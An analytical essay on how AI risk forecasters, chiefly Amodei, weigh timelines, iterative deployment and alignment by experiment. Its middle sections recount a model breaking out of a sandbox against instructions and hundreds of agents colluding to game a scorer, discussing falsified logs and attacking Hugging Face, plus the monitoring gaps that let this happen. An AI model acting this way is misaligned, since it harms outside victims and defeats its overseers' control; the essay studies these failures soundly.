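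The respondents agreed much more about when AGI would arrive than about how dangerous it would be. The middle half gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by some year between 2031 and 2036, but their risk figures ran from 14 to 50 percent. The latest date anyone gave for a 50 percent chance was 2045, so presumably nearly everyone thought AGI was likely to arrive by 2100. If so, most of the variation in their risk figures must have come from conditional risk, the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives.

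People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). Differences in dates accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in risk estimates. The correlation may understate the connection, because people who don't expect AGI until 2080 rarely go to such meetings, and a narrow spread of dates makes any correlation look weaker.

### Has Amodei's estimate risen as the date has approached?

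There is no clear sign that Dario Amodei's estimate of the risk has risen, since his range hardly moved between 2023 and 2026. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), the extended version of his Bloomberg interview, he says "it's getting to be a bigger and bigger risk", but he later stands by the old range.

Those statements can be reconciled. Amodei told Bloomberg that his whole career had felt like a "smooth exponential", in which little seems to happen until suddenly a great deal does. Someone who expects that pattern and then sees it learns only that AI is on schedule. Suppose Amodei's probability that AGI would arrive rose from 85 to 95 percent between 2023 and early 2026, while his estimate of the risk if it did arrive stayed the same. An overall risk estimate of 25 percent would have risen to about 28 percent. Since he gives a range as wide as 10 to 25 percent, he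 might well not revise it for so small a change.

He may also dislike revising the figure on principle. In the interview he described swinging between "I'm not worried" and panic as a sign of immature decision-making, and compared the right attitude to a surgeon's calm. This is a sensible way to run a company, but it makes a steady public number weak evidence of a steady private estimate.

By September 2026, Amodei no longer thought AI was on schedule. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build its successors, which developers call recursive self-improvement. He also cited the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems, and called for the industry to slow its gains in capability.

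### Less time to prepare

Faster progress can raise the total risk estimate even for someone already certain that AGI is coming, because it can increase conditional risk. Researchers have less time to find out why models misbehave and to test remedies, outside evaluators have less time to check the work, and governments have less time to pass laws. As a hypothetical example, if catastrophe is 35 percent likely after one more year of preparation and 20 percent likely after three, losing two years raises that person's total by 15 points. That is more than twice as much as Amodei's total could rise if he went from 80 percent sure that AGI will arrive to certain.

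Amodei argues for slowing down because he expects powerful AI to be safer if it arrives a little later. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" if developers used the time for alignment.

He thinks some extra years are worth more than others. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment risks seemed to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show such behaviour, so he thinks researchers could now learn far more from an added year. On this view, a forecaster should count only the years before AGI in which researchers have capable models to study.

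In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (October 2025) estimated the chance of AI takeover under several levels of effort. The estimates ranged from 7 percent with about ten years of preparation and strong political support to 75 percent with almost no dedicated effort. For someone who already expects AGI, no change in the probability of its arrival could make nearly as large a difference. But time accounts for only part of the difference, because governments and companies also try much harder in the safer scenarios.

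He applied similar reasoning to Anthropic in his response to Amodei's January essay. He thought the chance of takeover would still be perhaps 20 percent if the company led its rivals by three months, and substantially lower if it led by two or three years and used that time well on safety. He didn't expect Anthropic to get a lead that long.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors want a much longer delay. *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes an agreement between the United States and China that would put off superintelligence from around 2030 to around 2040. Kokotajlo doesn't expect governments to adopt it.

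New evidence can cut a year from the expected time to prepare within a few months. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 because of about three months of new evidence. In November, Lifland and colleagues warned that companies were not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, which they now thought likely to arrive within about a year.

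If, as Amodei argues, gaining a year or two would greatly reduce the risk, then unexpectedly losing a year or two should greatly increase it. His September essay says progress has sped up drastically, yet Fortune still gave his risk estimate as 10 to 25 percent that month. Fortune may have repeated an old figure. If the range is still his, he must think that alignment research has gone better than he expected, that companies will in fact slow down, or that his old estimate already allowed for a sudden acceleration.

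## Does releasing AI in steps keep failures small enough to learn from?

Someone who expects AGI within years can still give moderate odds of catastrophe if the mistakes along the way are likely to be small. OpenAI has made the fullest public case for expecting this. Its policy of iterative deployment is to release successively stronger systems so that developers can find and fix faults while the stakes are still limited.

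### How release came to count as a safety measure

In 2019 OpenAI held back GPT-2, a text generator that is primitive by current standards, because it worried about malicious use. In its 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it used to picture AGI as a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. Weak systems could teach little about such a jump, so it made sense to practise for it by treating them with more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI now regards the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems. If that is right, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, partly by releasing it.

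Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to this history. He had worked on the GPT-2 release and pointed out that it was already iterative deployment, since the company released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each. Fortune (2025) reported that he also worried the statement biases OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. A company that releases AI in small steps still has to decide whether to require strong evidence of safety before each step or to go ahead unless someone has shown that the step is dangerous.

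Altman had set out the policy two years earlier in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). He wanted to deploy weaker versions of the technology so that society would face as few "one shot to get it right" situations as possible. Gradual change would give people and governments time to understand the systems and pass laws while little was at stake.

Altman wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that many at OpenAI thought it would be safest if AGI came soon and the takeoff, the passage from the first AGI to much stronger systems, was slow. Coordination seemed easier if AGI came soon, and there would be less of a "compute overhang", a stock of spare computing power that a new discovery could put to use all at once. A slow takeoff would then leave time to solve the safety problem by experiment. For someone who believes this, an early date for AGI is no reason to raise the risk estimate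 and may be a reason to lower it.

Releasing AI in steps is reassuring only if the takeoff is slow, though, and Altman was not confident that it would be. He thought AGI might accelerate its own progress. Even if the transition started slowly, he expected the final stages to happen "pretty quickly," and a chance to correct mistakes would matter most in those stages.

### One turn of the loop

A developer releases a model, watches how it fails, repairs the faults and gives society time to adjust before releasing a stronger one. The release can be internal. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes one such cycle among the company's own staff.

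The model could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave some staff access and monitored what it did. Earlier models had stopped when they hit the limits of their sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to contain them, but this one often kept trying. In one case, OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post them on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and posted the results on GitHub.

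OpenAI's tests had missed this kind of behaviour. Its safety controls also checked actions one at a time, and a series of individually acceptable actions can have a result nobody would have approved. The company paused access and built new tests from the failures. It trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can halt it. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access.

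Staff could do all of this without anyone outside the company adapting. Adaptation is the slowest part of the loop and the hardest to observe. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) recalled that AI had passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a computer holds a conversation like a person, and that daily life "just kept going". Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* had made a similar point, describing progress as one smooth curve that looks vertical ahead and flat behind.

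People may have carried on as usual because they adapted easily, or because they barely noticed. OpenAI next observed that most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search, which favours the second explanation. Releasing a system gives people a chance to adapt, but many won't take it.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, proposed that governments work in steps too, by agreeing on safeguards now, learning from experience and strengthening the rules as AI improves. Governments would then learn from each step as companies do, though legislatures rarely move faster than software companies.

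### What has to be true for the loop to protect anyone

The loop limits the damage only if four conditions hold:

- Dangerous faults show up first in weaker systems. A fault that appears only above some level of ability gives no warning.
- Early damage is recoverable. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it has published.
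- Repairs take less time than the next jump in capability. Otherwise developers are always fixing yesterday's system.
- The systems in public use are close to the strongest in existence. If they are far behind, the public is adapting to the wrong thing.

OpenAI's GitHub episode was harmless, but it shows that a disclosure can be impossible to undo. The company quickly closed the posting, which revealed a better way to train a small language model. By then, other participants in the benchmark had seen the method, and several later records credit it. A recipe for a pathogen would have been just as hard to take back.

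Some invented numbers illustrate the condition about repair time. Suppose a company releases a new model every three months and needs six months to repair each new kind of fault. By the time it has fixed the January model's faults in July, the April and July models are already out. From then on, there are always two generations of unrepaired faults. This may be tolerable if each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last. But if AI-assisted research cuts the gap between models to one month while repairs still take six, the backlog grows to six generations.

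Repairs could also speed up. In August 2026, OpenAI said it expected models to soon do most security work, including defending against other models. The backlog would then stay manageable as long as the AI doing the repairs was reliable.

### The continuity assumption

Google DeepMind's safety plans also rely on progress in steps. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), Rohin Shah and colleagues at the company give "approximate continuity" as one of their assumptions, meaning that general capabilities won't make large sudden jumps as long as the inputs, chiefly computing power and research effort, increase gradually. Researchers can then test their methods on each generation and discover mistaken assumptions as they go. They can plan for the next few increases in scale without already having a method that would control an arbitrarily capable AI.

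Shah and colleagues also consider a case where the assumption fails badly, in which AI goes in a single step from 2025's chatbots to a system that makes all human economic activity obsolete. They think it very likely that there would then be some major problem nobody had foreseen.

The continuity assumption does not limit how fast AI improves in calendar time. If automated researchers multiplied the research effort a hundredfold in a year, capabilities could rise enormously that year without violating the assumption, and repairs could fall too far behind to catch up. Shah and colleagues allow for this possibility and suggest that AI would have to take over more of the safety work if progress accelerated.

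Gradual improvement can also abruptly change what a system can accomplish. If a cyberattack needs 20 steps in a row to succeed, an AI that gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes the attack about 1 percent of the time. At 95 percent reliability it succeeds 36 percent of the time, and at 99 percent it succeeds 82 percent of the time. Something similar may have happened with OpenAI's long-running model. Earlier models stopped when the sandbox blocked them, but this one was somewhat more persistent and got through in an hour.

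### Is there a second try?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think smooth progress wouldn't save anyone. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that engineers normally make things safe by learning from failures, but that this won't work for the first AI able to overpower humanity. Its developers can study and correct every earlier system, but if they make a serious mistake with this one, nobody gets to try again. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach after launch.

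Capability can rise smoothly and still cross that threshold. Nobody knows where the threshold is, so a company might cross it with an upgrade it considered routine.

Christiano answered an earlier version of this argument in 2022. He agreed that developers would have to get the first critical attempt right, but thought they could learn something useful from earlier failures. On this view, releasing AI in steps narrows the gap between the last system that people can correct and the first that they can't. If the two are nearly alike, most of what developers learned from one should apply to the other. Society can also raise the level of capability an AI would need to escape correction. Software with fewer security holes is harder to attack, for example, so an AI that could overpower the world of 2026 might fail against a better defended one.

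However small the steps are, the stronger system has a real opportunity to take over and the weaker one doesn't. An AI that behaves well because misbehaving would fail can produce the same test results as one that its developers have aligned, and smaller steps don't help tell them apart. Christiano's reply therefore works only if researchers can find out through experiments why a model behaves well.

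Taking smaller steps also means taking more of them, and the risks add up. Suppose AI goes from its present level to far beyond human ability in ten releases, each with an independent 2 percent chance of a failure that nobody can undo. The chance of at least one such failure is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. Twenty releases at 1 percent each also give about 18 percent, so halving the size of the steps does not by itself lower the total risk. If developers learn enough from the smaller steps to cut the risk of each to 0.5 percent, the total falls to a little under 10 percent.

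These figures are also invented, but they show how someone can trust the loop of releasing and learning and still arrive at a range like Amodei's. Each release looks fairly safe, but the small risks add up over many releases.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The programmer Willison (2026) calls it the first widely reported case of an AI model attacking another company on its own. The incident is the best available evidence on whether failures stay small enough to learn from.

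OpenAI let Greenblatt and two METR staff members investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark of hacking skill. The agents ran on several models, including one that the investigators describe as highly persistent, and OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure the full extent of the agents' abilities.

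The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. OpenAI had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks, and those agents began looking for ways to cheat. While looking, they discovered other agents through shared software, and one of them set up a message board. More than 50 agents joined within hours, and about 1,200 eventually used it to exchange over 70,000 messages and files. They organised large joint projects to fool the program that scored the test. Some agreed to spoil their own chances so that the others could learn something.

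The attack grew out of these projects. The agents hoped that Hugging Face's private data would show them how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them found working login credentials exposed on the internet, and the next day hundreds of agents switched to the attack and got into the company's servers. About 700 agents took part. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they reasoned that it would help the group's research and because they tended to help their peers.

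The investigators had only six days at OpenAI between them. They did not examine earlier incidents during training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or the company's repair plans. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their text, but they say they noted any removal that mattered to their conclusions. Their account is therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved that week, but weaker evidence of why the company failed to prevent that behavior.

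An optimist can argue that this failure came early and did bearable damage, and that people responded to it, whereas a similar failure with a stronger system could have been disastrous. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face closed the holes, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials, and found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. The agents were trying to get a passing score. When they discussed falsifying the records of their own actions, the aim in every case investigators saw was to trick the automated scorer, and investigators found no sign of an attempt to deceive people. Politicians also reacted quickly. On 23 July two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that cited the incident.

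But it is hard to credit this to releasing AI in steps. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model mainly responsible as an "internal-only research model prototype" that the company did not intend to release. The public had no chance to get used to the model, and its victims were the first outsiders to learn what it could do.

OpenAI had also had a warning. On 20 July, a week after the attack died down, it wrote that it had restored staff access to its long-running model several weeks earlier. So it had apparently seen a persistent model break out of a sandbox, and built safeguards in response, before the hacking test began. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, explained that the company's monitoring had concentrated on internal use of its strongest models and on their main training runs, and had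 not covered every run that used tools. OpenAI had fixed the problem where staff first noticed it but not elsewhere, and the hacking test seems to have been one of the runs it wasn't monitoring.

A company can't learn much from a failure until it knows what happened, and even the size of the attack took weeks to emerge. People had first believed that one or two agents were involved, as Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) noted after the two reports came out on 26 August.

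The incident is decent evidence that dangerous faults give some warning, because a smaller escape came before the large one, but it is much weaker evidence that developers act on the warning in time. The damage was recoverable in large part because of what the agents happened to be trying to do. If seven hundred agents with the same access had been trying to destroy data, Hugging Face would have had a much harder recovery.

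### Did the repair come before the next jump?

OpenAI made substantial repairs. It immediately stopped its strongest models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then decided case by case what could resume. It isolated untrusted code more strongly and removed shared services that agents might exploit. It now monitors every trial-and-error training run and every evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting something worrying. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to halt the work. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers.

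A system like that could have made a real difference in July. The message board had over 50 users within a few hours and hundreds of attackers three days later, so an alarm in the first hour would have come before nearly all of the harm. But the system would have had to recognise the first messages as a problem.

The next jump in capability came before the repairs were finished. On 7 August, 25 days after the end of the period the outside investigators studied, OpenAI determined that its coming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest on its own scale. On 18 August a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold because OpenAI had not yet moved them to the new safeguards. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did reach that level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security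 flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI fixed problems before they became dangerous by holding work back, including pausing some training. Learning from failures through gradual release therefore depends on a company's willingness to slow down as well as its skill at fixing problems.

By November OpenAI was applying deployment in steps from the start of a model's life. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published on 18 November, divides the work into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with safeguards for each. During research, OpenAI contains the model in a sandbox. When staff begin to use the model, the company tests its alignment and watches it closely. When the model is released to the public, OpenAI adds protection against misuse by large numbers of people.

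The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, and that work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway. It also says that OpenAI can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted isolation alone could not contain highly capable models, and that monitoring now covers all internal use of tools.

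This is a considerable change from 2023, when the main purpose of deployment was to let the world discover faults while they were minor. OpenAI now treats a model as potentially dangerous before anyone outside the company has used it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, goes further and says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses trial and error. A company that needs this documentation has less faith that it can wait and see what goes wrong.

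### Stronger models that the public can't use

Public release can prepare society only for systems like those released. In November 2026, Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had models "far more powerful" than their public ones. Mills's sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, said that these models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

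The sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" is imprecise. Mills also notes that the internal models have not yet surpassed human intellect in virtually every field. Still, there is public evidence of the gap, at least in mathematics. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other problems. Neither company denied the gap in the replies Mills quotes. OpenAI's spokesperson said its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic's said the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

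Some gap between the strongest models and those the public uses is unavoidable, because a company has to build a model before it can test it, and careful testing takes months. How much that delay matters depends on the pace of progress. If the ability of the best models doubled every six months, a public six months behind would be using systems half as capable as the strongest. If it doubled every two months, the same delay would leave the public with systems an eighth as capable. So if progress speeds up, the public will know less and less about the strongest models even if companies test for the same length of time, and testing longer for safety would widen the gap further.

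Withholding a dangerous model may still be the right decision, and someone who believes in iterative deployment can accept that. OpenAI anticipated this in its 2025 statement, saying that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it might limit the model to trusted users or release tools and technologies the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. Mills reports that a similar idea is now under discussion, in which outsiders would get products for science or business while the strongest models stayed internal. The public would receive many of the benefits, but people can't learn from a new drug or a mathematical proof how the model that produced it behaves when a sandbox blocks what it is trying to do.

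Outside inspectors could supply some of the missing scrutiny. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would work on its premises to evaluate its models and safeguards. The inspectors may find faults that staff have missed or grown used to. But they can't adapt to AI on society's behalf, because employers and legislators will go on planning around the AI they can use.

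Keeping a model inside a company also leaves it close to valuable targets, including the computers used to train the model's successors. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills. OpenAI had never chosen to let the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack outside the company.

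## Can alignment be worked out by experiment on existing models?

Releasing AI in small steps protects people only if researchers can work out why one model misbehaves and apply what they learn to the next. Amodei believes they can. He assumes empirical tractability, meaning that researchers can work out alignment through experiments on existing models and can improve their methods as the models improve. Someone who accepts this can expect AGI within two years and still give good odds of avoiding catastrophe. But if any sufficiently capable AI will try to seize power however its developers train it, good behaviour in today's models doesn't show that more capable ones will be safe. Amodei therefore addresses that possibility in *The Adolescence of Technology* before he describes any remedies.

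### Why an AI might seek power

The argument for near-certain doom, as Amodei reconstructs it, has four steps:

1. Developers train a model to achieve many different goals in many different settings, such as writing an app, proving a theorem or designing a drug.
2. Some strategies help with nearly all of these goals, and gaining power is one of them. Money, computers and influence are useful whatever the task.
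3. The model generalises the lesson. It acquires either a taste for power or a way of reasoning about tasks that predictably leads to seeking power.
4. To the model, the real world is just another task, so it seeks power there too, at people's expense.

AI researchers call the second step instrumental convergence, because the same means are useful for very different goals. The argument doesn't require malice or a mistake by any particular company, so it can support estimates above 90 percent. Amodei says the argument goes back at least 20 years and calls it the intellectual basis of predictions that AI will inevitably destroy humanity.

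He doesn't deny that power is useful. He mostly disputes the third step, a prediction about what a model will learn from millions of training environments. In his experience such predictions keep turning out wrong, and people who don't build AI every day underestimate how often a "clean-sounding" story fails. He thinks the pessimists have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for a proof.

He also thinks the argument hides assumptions, above all that a model is "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and works out everything it does from that goal. Anthropic's researchers have found instead that a model picks up a wide range of humanlike motivations, or "personas", from human writing during pre-training. Later training mostly seems to select among these personas rather than install a new goal. It can also teach the model how to carry out a task, so the model doesn't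 have to derive its methods from the goal. For example, a model that has learned to write software like a conscientious engineer may never consider whether taking over a power station would help it finish.

Amodei is just as dismissive of the opposite view, that an AI trained to obey has no source of dangerous impulses. He attributes this view to the AI scientist Yann LeCun. Amodei writes that developers "grow" models more than they build them, and that the results have included obsessions, flattery, blackmail and cheating. He concludes that misalignment is a real risk, though not inevitable or, "from first principles", even probable.

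### What the reply proves

If the third step is doubtful, as Amodei argues, this argument alone can't justify a 95 percent chance of catastrophe. His claim that misalignment isn't probable from first principles means that pure reasoning can't show it to be likely, but pure reasoning may be equally unable to show that it is unlikely. A reader could agree with the whole passage and have no more reason to put the risk at 25 percent than at 5 or 50.

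The old argument also can't be dismissed unless it is very unlikely to be right. Someone who gives it a 10 percent chance of being right, and thinks catastrophe is nearly certain if it is, must put the risk at almost 10 percent before counting any other danger.

Amodei says in a footnote that the simple story contains further assumptions, which he doesn't discuss. He thinks they should make people less worried about that particular story but more worried about behaviour nobody has anticipated.

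### The pessimistic case that Amodei accepts

The more moderate case is that training produces many strange behaviours for many reasons. Some of them will be coherent and persistent, especially as models become able to work on longer tasks, and some of those will be destructive. As models become more capable, the behaviours that now harm individuals could come to threaten everyone. This argument doesn't depend on a general law that AIs seek power.

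Amodei gives some deliberately odd examples. A model might learn from science fiction to expect that AIs rebel, or decide that humanity deserves extinction for the way it treats animals. It might conclude that it is in a video game where the goal is to eliminate the other players. It might develop a personality that would count as paranoid or violent in a person. It might even seek power because it is imitating a character who enjoys being an evil mastermind, without calculating what the power is for.

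He compares this to the way people grow up. Most learn not to hurt others, but brain abnormalities, mistreatment or grievances lead a small fraction to do terrible harm. He worries that a flaw in training could produce a much more powerful version of such a person.

This case can lead to almost any estimate of catastrophe, depending on how many dangerous quirks researchers find and fix. Suppose, using invented numbers, that training leaves a powerful model with 200 persistent quirks, each with an independent 1 percent chance of being catastrophic. If researchers find and fix 99 percent of the catastrophic quirks, the chance that at least one remains is about 2 percent. It rises to about 18 percent if they fix 90 percent, and to about 63 percent if they fix half. Experiments could in principle show which of these rates is closest to the real one, but researchers can't count the quirks they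 have missed.

Success on weak models is also not a reliable guide to that rate. Amodei thinks hidden flaws are particularly likely to appear when AI becomes more powerful than people, because it then has many more ways to act, including ways to deceive them. This is a large concession from someone who relies on experiments, since all of the experiments so far have been on models less powerful than people.

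### The four remedies

To improve the odds, Amodei relies on training, inspection, disclosure and law.

Anthropic uses a training method called Constitutional AI, in which it writes down values and principles for Claude and trains it to follow them. The version of this document published in January 2026 mostly explains principles and the reasons for them, instead of listing things Claude mustn't do. No list could cover everything millions of users ask for, and Amodei thinks a model with a stable character will cope better with situations nobody foresaw. He compares the document to "a letter from a deceased parent sealed until adulthood". His goal for 2026 was to train Claude so that it almost never violates the spirit of the document. He called this realistic, but only with "extraordinary and rapid efforts".

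Inspection means interpretability, the attempt to understand the calculations inside a model. Ordinary tests show only how a model behaves in situations the testers thought of. Amodei compares interpretability to a watchmaker opening a watch that keeps perfect time today and finding a worn part. Anthropic can identify tens of millions of "features" in Claude that correspond to concepts people understand, and can strengthen some of them to change what the model does. It has also traced the "circuits" behind tasks such as rhyming, and uses these methods to look for signs of deception before releasing a model.

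Training and inspection are supposed to correct each other. One hypothesis at Anthropic is that a model learns to simulate characters during pre-training, much as it would predict a character's next line in a novel, and that the constitution describes the character to play. If so, researchers should be able to find something like psychological traits inside the model, and Anthropic is working on ways to test this. Because the hypothesis could turn out to be wrong, it is a good example of what Amodei means by an empirical approach.

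He also wants companies to monitor their models in use and publish what goes wrong, so that others know what to look for. Anthropic's reports on new models often run to hundreds of pages. He thinks only legislation can deal with companies that don't take these steps. He favours starting with laws that require transparency, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and adding stricter rules if the evidence of danger becomes more specific.

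Amodei is optimistic about the combination and worries more about the laws and the least responsible companies than about the science. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and says that people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. If he still stands by a figure of 25 percent, he must be far from sure that people will make them.

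### Is power-seeking a habit or a fact about plans?

Amodei's critics say he has refuted an argument that nobody serious makes. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the "monomaniacal" AI a clear straw man and quotes Yudkowsky's explanation of where it came from. Yudkowsky's best-known example is a superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips. He gave it one goal to make the mechanics easier to explain, and says the result is the same for an AI that wants paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, because extra metal and energy would help it get more of all of them.

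Yudkowsky is right that a model with many humanlike motives isn't safe merely because it has many, and this answers half of Amodei's objection. But Amodei also doubts that models choose their actions by working backwards from results, and Yudkowsky's point doesn't address that doubt.

Several commenters on LessWrong argued that power-seeking is a property of effective planning and has little to do with how companies train AI in 2026. If controlling more resources makes success more likely, a sufficiently good planner will discover this, just as businesses and armies have. The commenters think today's models seem harmless in this respect because the models aren't yet very powerful. They also think Amodei misdescribed the argument by treating single-minded pursuit of results as a hidden assumption, when it is one of the argument's conclusions.

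The best answer is that knowing about an incentive doesn't compel anyone to act on it. One commenter imagines two programming agents. The first considers every possible action and picks the one most likely to produce working software, so it has a reason to consider taking over the world. The second has learned habits that produce good code. It could follow an argument for taking over the world, and even find it sound, but training hasn't shaped it to act on such arguments. Similarly, plenty of people can see how lying would advance their careers but don't go looking for opportunities to lie.

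Both kinds of thinking can be useful to people. Getting to the Moon takes reasoning from the goal, but experts in established fields often do better by relying on trained judgement. Existing language models also seem to work largely by trained judgement. If they can reach AGI without changing much in that respect, developers may have some freedom to decide how relentlessly the AGI pursues results.

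Mowshowitz doubts that the freedom will last. He regards the psychological complexity of current models as a way of coping with their limitations, and expects it to disappear as the limitations do. He adds that an AI that valued virtue or followed rules, rather than caring only about results, could also conclude that more power would help. That is true, but the rules could still matter a great deal, because an AI that gathers resources only by means its rules permit is much less dangerous than one that will steal them.

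Who is right may depend on how developers train models. Predicting text gives a model immediate feedback on every guess, which favours imitation. A project that takes weeks gives feedback only at the end, so success depends more on planning. Companies very much want AI that can complete such projects. The shaped programmer therefore reasonably describes what developers could build, but commercial incentives favour making it more like the relentless one. Another reply is that even if one company builds an AI that doesn't seek power, a careless rival could build a stronger one that does. This danger is serious, but it comes from recklessness and doesn't show that alignment is impossible.

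Nobody has proved that capable agents must seek power. One LessWrong commenter who believes the strong version of this claim conceded that Amodei was not unreasonable to want a proof. Pessimists can point out that nobody has proved the reverse either.

### Evidence from weaker systems

Ryan Greenblatt objects that even if Amodei were right about every existing model, experiments on those models would be only weak evidence about the systems that may follow. He thinks AI may soon automate AI research and pack many years of ordinary progress, perhaps decades, into one year. The resulting systems could work on quite different principles from today's.

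Supervision would also get harder. Researchers can usually examine what a current model did and decide whether it was acceptable. Greenblatt expects vastly superhuman systems to take many actions that people couldn't understand even after a long investigation, and to be far better at pursuing distant goals. He thinks AI takeover would be very likely if developers had no more control over such systems than they have over current ones.

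Amodei can't easily answer that AI won't progress so quickly, because he writes in the same essay that the current generation of AI may be one or two years from building the next generation by itself. Yet he discusses the danger mainly as if progress would level off at a "country of geniuses". Mowshowitz objects that such a country would immediately start working on better AI, so asking how to live beside it for several years is mostly the wrong question.

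One possible reply to Greenblatt's objection is that AI will hit diminishing returns, so that further gains in intelligence will soon matter less than slow experiments and other practical limits. Some readers think Amodei expects this. The reply would weaken the objection, but it rests on a prediction about AI progress, which experiments on alignment don't support.

A better reply is that people have to align just the next system, which is only somewhat better than the current one and can help align the one after that. They never have to align a vastly superhuman system with methods from 2026. If the first country of geniuses is hostile, it makes little difference whether anyone could have controlled its successors. A trustworthy one would give people millions of brilliant AIs to work with on the harder problem of aligning those successors, including whether to build them at all.

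This reply narrows the disagreement considerably, because experiments on existing models only have to make the first AI systems that take over alignment research trustworthy enough for the job, rather than show how to control every future AI. Those systems will resemble existing models much more closely than later ones will. Greenblatt himself says that automating safety research might improve the methods in time, though he sees several ways for it to fail.

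### Getting AI to do the research

OpenAI turned this idea into a formal plan in 2023. AXRP's *24* (2023), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, describes the "Superalignment" team that OpenAI set up under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. The team gave itself four years to build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem. Leike thought that aligning the next model was substantially easier than aligning a superintelligence, a problem that people alive today might not be able to solve.

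He gave 80,000 Hours the main reason for expecting this to work: evaluating an answer is often easier than producing it. A mathematician can check a proof that would have taken her a lifetime to find. If alignment research is similar, people could let AI generate many ideas and keep the good ones.

Alignment research is only partly similar. People can check whether a new method catches more lies in a test, or whether code does what its author claims, but they can't readily check whether a method will still work on a system much more intelligent than any in existence. The AI doing the research might also be misaligned, which would give it a reason to hide this and to propose methods that wouldn't expose it.

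AI also speeds up the capabilities work that makes alignment urgent. OpenAI said that AI agents were doing three days' work for every day its human researchers did (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). If AI multiplied all research at the company by four, safety researchers would get four times as much done per month, but the next model would also arrive in a quarter of the time, so they would do no more work per model than before. To do more safety work per model, a company would have to give safety a larger share of the effort or slow its work on capabilities.

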